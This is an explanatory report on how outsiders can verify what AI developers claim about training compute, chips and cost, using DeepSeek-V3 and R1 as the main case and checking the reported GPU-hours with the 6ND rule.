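# The model provenance gap: verifying the compute history of AI models

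## Why a released model can be tested but its training cannot be checked

An AI model's compute history covers how much computation its training took, which chips were used, where and for how long they ran, what the training cost, and which earlier models the new one drew on. Developers publish some of these facts and withhold others. Anyone with access to a released model can test how well it performs, but outsiders have few ways to check what its developer reports about the training. The best-known dispute concerns DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million and a chip time about a tenth of what the American company Meta had reported for a model with similar scores.

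### What training is and how to count it

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, usually called a weight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The trained model consists of these weights, and a user needs only a fairly short program to run them.

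Training has two main stages, pre-training and post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, describes pre-training as the stage in which developers train the network at massive scale on a simple task such as predicting the next word. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In post-training, which covers everything afterwards, developers tune the model to follow instructions, match human preferences, and improve at particular skills such as coding. In 2024 pre-training took nearly all of the computing, but that has been changing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a figure for pre-training alone covers less of a recent model's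 history than of V3's.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions. Pre-training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert assessment on the law blog Inside Privacy.

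Developers often report GPU-hours instead. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour. A thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. To get from GPU-hours to FLOP one needs two more numbers, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the training run achieves:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

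Utilisation is always well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. When Meta trained Llama on 16,384 H100s, it got about 400 trillion from each, a utilisation of 41%. At that rate, one GPU-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. But the H100's peak doubles to 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format, and DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of V3's training. A count of GPU-hours is therefore hard to interpret without the chip type, the number format and the utilisation.

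How much an outsider can examine depends on how the model is released. Some developers offer a model only through an API (application programming interface), so users send text to the developer's servers and get text back but never receive the weights. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run, inspect and modify, and cannot recall them afterwards. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are both open-weight models of this kind. "Open-weight" implies less disclosure than "open source". When the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, examined DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, it found published weights and a description of the architecture but neither the training data nor the training code. It concluded that outsiders could not validate many of DeepSeek's efficiency claims, although it added that some calculations suggested there was truth to them.

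### Repeating a test

When a developer reports a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, others can check it by giving the model the same questions. The research group Epoch AI did this for models released between 2023 and 2025, comparing developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results. Most reported scores were consistent with Epoch AI's, and systematic overstatement was rare.

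A released model's test score can depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of the GPQA test, changing only the hosting company, or provider, and averaging four runs for each. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy for GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, ranged from roughly 0% to 85% across providers. Each question offers four possible answers, so blind guessing would earn about 25%, and a score near zero cannot measure what GLM-4.6 knows. The low scores came largely from requests that providers refused because of rate limits and from replies that arrived empty or cut off. Epoch AI deliberately counted all of these as wrong answers, which it does not do in its ordinary evaluations.

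A model's test score can also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 15%.

An investigator can still track down these faults, because the model is available to test again. If the weights are open, the investigator can also compare a provider's version with a reference copy. In August 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) set up its own copies of three open-weight models from the official files and compared commercial providers' versions with them. On one reasoning test, the most restrictive providers of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference score or less, mainly because they cut answers short. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. An outsider can also repeat a test on an API-only model, but has no such copy for telling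 a weak model from a badly served one.

### Why scores do not reveal the training run

A training run cannot be tested in the same way. It happened once, in data centres that the developer controlled or rented, and all that remains is the weights and any logs the developer kept. The amount of computing used cannot be inferred from how well the model performs, as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B show. The test results below come from DeepSeek, which tested both models itself. Each developer reported its own GPU-hours. Meta's figure is from the model card (a standard information sheet) for *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole family.

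| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours reported | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.788 million (H800) |
| Weights in use for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 73.3 | 75.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 51.1 | 59.1 |
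| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The scores are close on general knowledge and following instructions, and V3 is well ahead in science and mathematics. Yet Meta reported eleven times as much chip time as DeepSeek, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* as soon as the report appeared. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, so the two figures are roughly comparable, though the ratio in FLOP may not be exactly eleven because the number formats differ.

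Much of the gap between the two models comes from their design. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all its weights to process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network made of many sub-networks. Only a few of them process any given token, so V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. The arithmetic per token grows with the number of weights in use, and both models trained on a similar number of tokens.

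The comparison relies on DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours, which are disputed. If DeepSeek understated them, the two histories were less different than the table suggests. V3's published files show its design, so even someone who distrusts the GPU-hours can work out that each token took far less arithmetic than in Llama. However, the files do not record the number of training tokens or of any abandoned runs.

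Within the Llama 3.1 family, which one team built to similar recipes, scores rose with compute. The 8B, 70B and 405B versions took 1.46, 7.0 and 30.84 million GPU-hours and scored 73.0, 86.0 and 88.6 on MMLU by Meta's measurement. The pattern does not hold across developers, since the 70B model took about two and a half times V3's reported GPU-hours but scored lower on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Inferring compute from a score requires knowing the training recipe, which an outsider looking at an unfamiliar model does not know.

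Changing the training data can change a model's score with very little computing. When Meta included the practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks in the final phase of its 8B model's pre-training, the model's results on held-out problems rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively. The same change had almost no effect on the 405B model's results. A developer can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek disclosed that it used answers from an internal version of its R1 model in V3's post-training. Some of the computing behind V3's mathematics scores was therefore used on a different model.

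### Five claims that need different evidence

A developer's account of how it trained a model contains at least five separate claims, and some could be right while others are wrong. The same number of FLOP can come from H800s or from chips that the export rules forbid, and a developer can report GPU-hours accurately but give a misleading price.

| Claim | What DeepSeek reported for V3 | Evidence that would bear on it |
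|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | 2.788 million GPU-hours, 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens | Model design, amount of data, chip speed, logs of the run |
| Chip type | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | Purchase records, signed reports from the chips, traces in the weights |
| Location | "Our cluster" | Shipping and data-centre records, power use |
| Cost | $5.576 million, at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour | Accounts, contracts, a list of what the figure includes |
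| Lineage (the earlier models behind it) | Post-training data partly from DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V2.5 | Comparison of weights and outputs with those of other models |

Officials who enforce export controls need to know the chip type and the location. The price of the run is of little use to them, and total compute helps only indirectly. A regulator whose rules begin at a compute threshold mainly needs the total FLOP and a decision on whether post-training and experiments count toward it.

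Investors care most about cost, especially whether a competitor could repeat the result for the same money. That is a separate question from how much it would cost to rent the compute for one successful run.

Researchers who measure efficiency want to know how much compute it takes to reach a given level of performance and how fast that amount is falling. They need to know both a model's training compute and its lineage, because if it learned from a stronger model's answers, its training methods may look more efficient than they are. Lineage also matters to companies that suspect a rival of distilling their models without permission.

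*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, separates the claims in much the same way. It has separate indicators for compute in the final training run, compute including experiments, hardware, cost, and the models from which a model is derived. It has no indicator for location, and the closest is the one for the compute provider.

### How much developers disclose

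For a large share of models, developers have made no statement about training that could be tested. In June 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, published a survey of training hardware. Ríos and colleagues took the 4,000 models with the most downloads in early May 2026 and gathered up to three documents for each: the model card, the GitHub code repository and any linked research paper. An automated classifier searched these for signs of which company made the training chips. It accepted strong signs, such as a mention of CUDA (Nvidia's programming platform), without further review and passed weaker ones to a language model for a judgement.

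Of the 3,876 models in the final count, 1,581 showed signs of Nvidia chips, and at least 40% had no recoverable sign of any chip maker. For closed models, the survey cites Epoch AI's database, which lists training hardware for only 38% of them, and some of those entries do not come from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have public links to several chip makers, but neither discloses which hardware trained which model.

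The survey probably overstates how much developers disclose. A repository can mention CUDA in its instructions for running a model, which is no evidence of how the developer trained it. An export official would also want to know whether a chip was an H800 or an H100, and "Nvidia" covers both. However, a classifier that reads three documents will miss statements made elsewhere, and according to the survey, some hardware information appears only in Chinese-language announcements.

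Developers that publish a model's weights may still disclose little else about it. The project page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists scores for 13 companies, with a mean of 41 out of 100. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open weights. IBM scored 95, which suggests that commercial secrecy does not rule out detailed disclosure. However, the scores are based on what companies disclose, and a detailed statement can still be false.

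DeepSeek's claim that it used 2,048 H800 chips was specific enough for others to try to check. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (April 2025) found no technical evidence that the company had evaded export controls, but could not independently confirm the claim. It calculated that DeepSeek's training methods would allow the reported efficiency on that hardware, which makes the claim plausible but does not show that it is true.

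In its assessment, the University of Virginia also considered reproducing the result by buying H800s, rewriting DeepSeek's low-level code and measuring whether training speeds up by the claimed factor of about 45. This would take a lot of time and money. Success would show that H800s could have done the job, but not that DeepSeek used them, because a developer with better chips could have published the same description. Simulation would be cheaper, but the university did not consider it conclusive. It called the difficulty of working back from a result to the hardware a gap in US capability, and suggested examining power consumption, materials and staffing instead. It did not suggest examining the model's weights, which analysts later found can carry traces of the chips that trained them.

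## Establishing what a cost figure covers: the DeepSeek-V3 dispute

Testing a cost claim requires knowing what the figure covers. DeepSeek's $5.576 million for V3 is the rental value of the chips during the final training run, and much of the argument about it came from people who thought it covered more. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the GPU-hours for three stages of training and multiplies them by an assumed rent of $2 per hour for an H800.

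| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension is further training that lets the model handle longer texts, in this case up to 128,000 tokens. The full cluster of 2,048 H800s could have done the post-training in about two and a half hours.

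The pre-training figure agrees with others in the same report. DeepSeek states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.664 million GPU-hours and about 54 days, which fits the company's statement that pre-training took less than two months. This rules out an arithmetic error, but someone who invented the figures could also have made them agree.

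DeepSeek may never have paid $2 an hour for its chips. Soon after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that outsiders did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented them. He quoted the report as placing the run on "our own cluster", but the current version reads "our cluster". If DeepSeek owned the chips, $5.576 million is roughly what it would have cost to rent them for the same amount of time.

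DeepSeek also wrote that the total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model and retrain it to see how much that component contributes. The table also has no line for salaries, data collection or testing.

### How much the hourly price matters

At $1.50 per GPU-hour the same run would cost $4.2 million, and at $3 it would cost $8.4 million. Prices others have used for the closely related H100 mostly fall within or near that range. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates training costs from the cloud company RunPod's on-demand prices of $2.49 to $2.69 per hour on 28 April 2026, which would put V3 at $6.9 million to $7.5 million. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $1.17 per hour in July 2026 for a very large data-centre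 operator that owns its H100s, which would put V3 at $3.3 million. These figures all date from well over a year after the run, so they indicate how far prices vary and not what DeepSeek would have paid in 2024.

Two cost estimates can therefore differ by a factor of two even when they assume similar chip time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to DeepSeek's 2.788 million. But it estimates the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because its implied rate is only $1.16 per GPU-hour.

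No plausible price per GPU-hour explains the difference between DeepSeek's figure and the hundreds of millions of dollars that critics later cited. For the run to cost $500 million, each GPU-hour would have to cost about $179. At $2 per GPU-hour, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B comes to about $62 million, eleven times DeepSeek's figure, and that ratio stays the same at any price if the same price applies to both companies.

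### How the dispute developed

When DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, Willison took the figure to mean that a developer could train a near-frontier model for less than $6 million. Within weeks, Lambert objected that the cost of the final training run was a poor guide to the cost of developing such models. At this point the argument was mostly among specialists.

The V3 cost figure reached a much wider public after DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek had not yet published a cost for R1, and many people attached V3's figure to it. A week later Nvidia's shares fell, and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026). Investors had reason to care about the cost claim, since a developer that needed far fewer chips might buy far fewer from Nvidia. On the day of the fall, Fortune (2025) quoted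 Gavin Baker, who runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, calling the $6 million price tag for R1 "wildly misleading". As evidence, Baker cited DeepSeek's own sentence about the research it had left out of the figure.

Others focused on how many chips DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek was using 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. On 28 January, Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips* passed on a Financial Times report of an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm. SemiAnalysis published the estimate in more detail three days later.

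In February Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI division, joined the critics. Sun and Mackenzie (2025) quoted him as saying that Google's Gemini delivered more performance for its training cost than DeepSeek did. "We just don't talk about it very much," he added. Outsiders therefore had less information for checking Google's claim than for checking DeepSeek's.

### The evidence for 50,000 chips

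In the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs. Hopper is the Nvidia chip generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a later version for the Chinese market. They estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving users as well as training. The analysts estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and that operating them cost $944 million. They were "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

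heise online's *DeepSeek* broke SemiAnalysis's total down into 60,000 chips: 10,000 A100s from the previous generation, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. It suggested that Wang's number might come from a misunderstanding, because the three Hopper types add up to 50,000 but only a fifth of them are H100s. The difference matters for training, since the H20 has much less computing power than the other two.

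The free part of the SemiAnalysis article offers little checkable evidence for these numbers. It mentions that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions, and that DeepSeek's job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs. Both suggest a large fleet, but neither shows that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips or how many of them were H100s. The analysts referred readers to their Accelerator Model, a paid product, for the details, and their explanation of how DeepSeek got so many chips despite the export controls is behind the paywall. The public text doesn't name suppliers, include invoices, or give the period that the $944 million covers.

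The $1.6 billion figure probably depends heavily on the chip count, so an error in the count would also make the total wrong. Divided among 60,000 chips, it comes to about $27,000 per chip, including the servers. That is reasonable for a mixed fleet, given that Lambert puts the market price of a single H100 at $30,000.

Later evidence has supported one item on the list. CTV News reported that in September 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, though it did not say how many. In July 2026 a recording of an investor call leaked in which, according to Beliūnas, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke of a fleet of 20,000 GPUs. That is well below 50,000, but the count comes from a leaked call a year and a half later, and it cannot be compared with SemiAnalysis's list without the chip types. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and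 Li, 2026) says only that the viral comments were "widely attributed" to Liang.

### Run, research programme and fleet

People on both sides of the dispute compared figures for different things. One is the cost of renting chips for the final run. Another is the larger cost of the research programme that led to that run, including experiments, data and staff. A third is the purchase price of the chips, which their owners use for many projects over several years.

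| What the figure measures | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rental value of V3's final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| The run plus pre-training experiments, at $2 per GPU-hour | $17 million to $28 million | Calculated from Lambert's multiple |
| One year of DeepSeek's operations, all projects | Nearer $500 million | Lambert |
| Servers that DeepSeek and High-Flyer share | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |

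The second row starts from Lambert's judgement in Interconnects that pre-training experiments for V3 probably used two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported. Developers usually test ideas on many small models before starting a large run. Lambert's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training recipe for Tülu 3, and a table like DeepSeek's would count only the last of them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, similarly estimates that the final run of a large model may use a fifth or less of a programme's compute. For V3, a fifth would imply a total of about $28 million, the top of the range. Neither estimate draws on DeepSeek's records, and both leave out salaries.

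Lambert's $500 million is a rough estimate for a whole year, and it includes staff (the V3 report lists 139 technical authors) and projects other than V3. V3's share depends on how one divides shared costs. For the earlier V2, for example, DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. Patel and colleagues say this took several months. An accountant could charge that work to V2, split it between V2 and V3, or spread it over every later model that uses it.

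DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure and SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion figure can both be true, because the first covers one training run and the second covers the company's servers. A fleet of 50,000 chips running all year provides 438 million GPU-hours, of which V3's final run would use 0.6%. The 10,000 H800s alone would provide 88 million, of which the run would use about 3%. Patel and colleagues objected to treating the pre-training cost as the whole cost, which they compared to mistaking one item on a bill of materials for the price of the product. They did not dispute the number of GPU-hours.

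Some press coverage made the opposite mistake. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market, training costs range in the billions* presented the price of the fleet as the cost of training. Tom's Hardware wrote that the $1.6 billion undermined the idea that DeepSeek had reinvented AI training with dramatically lower investment. That figure does undermine the idea that a newcomer could match DeepSeek with only $6 million, but it has no bearing on how efficiently DeepSeek used its chips during the run, which the GPU-hours measure.

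There are also conflicts that cannot be settled by working out what the $5.576 million includes. One accusation is that DeepSeek used many more GPU-hours for the final run than it reported, which would make its figure false. Epoch AI found this accusation implausible. It saw no evidence of underreporting and thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of V3's design. Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s conflicts with SemiAnalysis's 10,000, and any claim that V3 trained on H100s conflicts with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s. Nvidia told Reuters that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, while US officials said that it had access to large volumes of H100s, as CTV News reported.

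The cost of the whole programme may become easier to establish if DeepSeek goes public. Companies that list normally have to publish audited accounts, and DeepSeek's could show what it spent on research and equipment each year, though probably not how many GPU-hours went into a particular model. Huxiu's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (November 2026) cited Chinese media reports that DeepSeek had hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. It also described podcasts in which people were still arguing that the $6 million figure was a misreading and that the true cost might be hundreds of millions.

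### The $294,000 figure for R1

DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1, $294,000, in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper in the journal Nature. Many reporters again treated the figure as the cost of a complete model, but the supplement shows that it covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model.

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens the ways of answering that earn a reward. It then prepared example answers for fine-tuning and trained R1 itself in several stages. The runs used 512 H800s, and DeepSeek again assumed a rent of $2 per hour per GPU.

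| Item | Time on 512 chips | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | About 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | About 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The table excludes V3-Base's pre-training and DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a smaller model on A100s. Adding V3-Base's pre-training and context extension brings the total to about $5.86 million, of which the $294,000 is 5%. This total still covers only the rental value of successful runs.

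Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* reported that training the model took $294,000 and 512 chips. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* contrasted the figure with a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. A foundation model is the general model that a developer adapts for particular uses, so the fair comparison would have been with V3. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* went further and compared the figure with a forecast of models costing $100 billion, although it mentioned the base model's $6 million cost.

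Simple multiplication would have exposed another error, the omission of R1-Zero from the reported training time. TechSpot and the Reuters report carried by CTV News both stated that R1 had trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $82,000, not $294,000. Almost all of the rest is the cost of training R1-Zero, which took more than twice as long as training R1.

More careful reports also described the costs imprecisely. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a news story republished from Nature, explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. But its subheading still gave $300,000 as the cost of making R1, and the text used "spent" for the $6 million, although DeepSeek had only calculated a rental cost. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that the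 figure excluded V3 and gave estimates for V3 of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. That range is hard to interpret without knowing whether each estimate covers the training run or the whole programme.

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because it would show that the company had more GPUs than its public account suggested. The figure DeepSeek eventually published implied that R1 used a quarter as many chips as the company had reported for V3. This does not refute SemiAnalysis, since the figure is DeepSeek's own, but Epoch AI had also estimated that R1's additional training cost only around $1 million. Epoch AI did not know how many answers the model generated at each training step and assumed about 65,000, whereas DeepSeek later reported 512.

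### Rules for counting

DeepSeek's disclosures were clear enough for a careful reader to see what they left out. But a developer that chooses which costs to count can make a model look cheap without stating anything false. This matters because some laws impose duties on developers whose models pass a threshold of cost or compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposed seven rules to make counts of cost and compute harder to manipulate.

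| Rule | Effect on a count for V3 |
|---|---|
| Count all the compute and technical cost that went into the system | Adds experiments, data preparation and the R1-series model that supplied training answers |
| Leave out open resources that already existed | Leaves out free software and public datasets |
| Let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Almost none, as all of V3's post-training came to $10,000 |
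| Allow reasonable estimates | Permits the $2 rent if DeepSeek justifies it |
| Require an itemised report that others can audit | Replaces three lines with an entry and a calculation for each activity |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Keeps the choice of hourly price from affecting the compute test |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | None on the count itself |

The rules would produce a figure between the two that dominated the dispute. Casper and colleagues define development as curating data, training models, building the software around them and testing. They leave out human labour, operations and hardware purchases, so neither the $1.6 billion in servers nor the $944 million in operating costs would count. Experiments would count, so if Lambert's multiple is right, V3's total would be at least $17 million to $28 million, before adding data preparation and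 testing.

The open-resources rule is harder to apply. V3's post-training data came partly from DeepSeek-V2.5, which DeepSeek had already released openly. To stop developers hiding costs by publishing half-finished models, the authors suggest that regulators might still count the cost of a developer's own release if it came out shortly before development of the new model began, for example within six months. DeepSeek would have to state when work on V3 started, which its cost table does not show.

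Casper and colleagues use V3 as their example of the "distillation loophole", in which a developer distils a new model from an existing one and counts only the new model's training. They argue that leaving out R1 made V3 look far cheaper than it was. Based on figures DeepSeek published later, the effect was probably smaller. If the model that supplied the answers took as much additional training as the released R1, including it would add only about 5% to V3's total. However, that model was internal, and DeepSeek has not published its compute. If it was built on a different base model, that model's pre-training might count too. For V3, leaving out the experiments therefore probably matters more than leaving out the model that supplied the answers, but the reverse could easily be true for a small model trained on a very large model's answers.

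Counting rules can also determine whether a law applies. Casper and colleagues report that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would let a developer ignore the teacher's training, while draft guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 would include it. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates V3's pre-training at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below that threshold. If the final run used a fifth of the programme's compute, counting every experiment would bring the total to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

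## Testing a compute claim by arithmetic

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 depends on its count of GPU-hours, which an outsider can test with simple arithmetic. The model's design and the amount of training data determine roughly how much computation the run needed. Dividing that by the reported GPU-hours gives the speed at which each chip must have run. If that speed is higher than the chip can reach, at least one of the reported figures is wrong.

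### The rule for training compute

The usual estimate is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. Researchers often shorten the rule to 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data.

The 6 is the number of operations per active weight for each training token, and it comes from three calculations. The first produces the model's prediction. The chip multiplies an incoming number by each active weight and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards from the error in the prediction. The second calculation passes the error back from each layer to the one before it, and the third works out how to change each weight. These also take two operations per weight each. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*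 lists the same three calculations for V3's layers.

In a mixture of experts, the chip does no arithmetic with the experts that a token skips, so only the active weights count. Each V3 token goes to 8 of the 256 "routed" experts in a layer. From the model's published configuration file, Epoch AI worked out how many weights these experts contain:

58 layers × 256 experts × 3 matrices × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion

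DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights. For each token, it uses one thirty-second of about 654 billion of them, or about 20 billion. It also uses the other 17 billion for nearly every token, which brings the total to about 37 billion, as DeepSeek reported. Anyone who downloads the files can therefore confirm N, the number of weights used per token, without trusting DeepSeek.

The rule is only approximate, mainly because it ignores part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek's own count of 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens. The rule gives 222 billion, 11% less. The paper's count for Llama 3.1 405B is within 1% of the rule's, and its count for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion weights is 9% below the rule's. Errors of this size hardly matter in a dispute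 about factors of ten.

### The sum for DeepSeek-V3

For V3's pre-training, the calculation has three steps:

1. Work: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. Chip time: 2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 = 9.6 billion seconds.
3. Speed: dividing the work by the time gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip.

Whether 343 trillion is plausible depends on the H800's peak speed. Nvidia slowed the links between H800s to comply with the export rules but left the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100's. However, the chip comes in two versions, and Epoch AI assumed the slower PCIe version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot. DeepSeek's report describes chips that have 132 processing blocks and are linked through Nvidia's NVSwitch, which fits the faster SXM version.

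| Peak used for comparison | Trillion FLOP per second | V3's utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, SXM | 989 | 35% |
| 8-bit, SXM | 1,979 | 17% |
| 8-bit, PCIe (Epoch AI's assumption) | 1,500 | 23% |

DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic but kept attention and some other parts in higher precision, so utilisation was between 17% and 35%, probably nearer 17%. Using DeepSeek's own count of 250 billion operations per token would raise the range to between 19% and 39%.

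The speed is also close to what Meta achieved. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million GPU-hours, or about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Meta's 400 trillion was measured on one configuration, whereas this average covers all the reported hours. DeepSeek's chips therefore needn't have run faster than Meta's for its claim to be true. Nearly all of the elevenfold gap in GPU-hours comes from V3 needing less than a tenth of the arithmetic.

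Someone who forgot to exclude the inactive experts would reach the opposite conclusion. With all 671 billion weights, the rule gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek's figures would look physically impossible because each chip would have had to run at about three times its 8-bit peak.

The stated schedule of about 54 days on 2,048 chips adds no evidence, because it works out to the same GPU-hours already used in the calculation.

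Epoch AI thought that the low utilisation needed more explaining than the low cost, and attributed it to traffic between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to send each token's data to the right experts and collect the results. Epoch AI estimated that if all this traffic went over the slower network between servers, just delivering the data to the experts would take more than 11 days. The return traffic and the backward calculations could push the total past the length of the whole run. DeepSeek reduced the problem by sending each token to at most four servers and overlapping communication with arithmetic. It still set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication.

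### How much a passing result proves

V3's figures pass the test, so 2,048 H800s could have done the reported pre-training in the reported time. Slower chips such as Nvidia's older A100, which has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second and no 8-bit floating-point mode, could not have reached the required speed. The H100 could have, because its arithmetic peaks are the same as the H800's, so the calculation cannot show which of the two DeepSeek used.

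DeepSeek is also the only source for the token count of 14.8 trillion. Epoch AI considered that figure reasonable for a model of V3's size, and Meta used a similar amount for Llama, but neither fact confirms it. The table below shows how the GPU-hours would change if the token count or the utilisation were wrong by a factor of two.

| Assumption | Total FLOP | GPU-hours needed | Rent at $2 per hour |
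|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| Half the tokens, or twice the utilisation | 1.6 × 10^24 or 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 million | $2.7 million |
| Twice the tokens | 6.6 × 10^24 | 5.3 million | $10.7 million |
| Half the utilisation | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.3 million | $10.7 million |
| Twice the tokens and half the utilisation | 6.6 × 10^24 | 10.7 million | $21.3 million |

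Even with both errors in the costly direction, V3 would have needed about a third of Llama's chip time.

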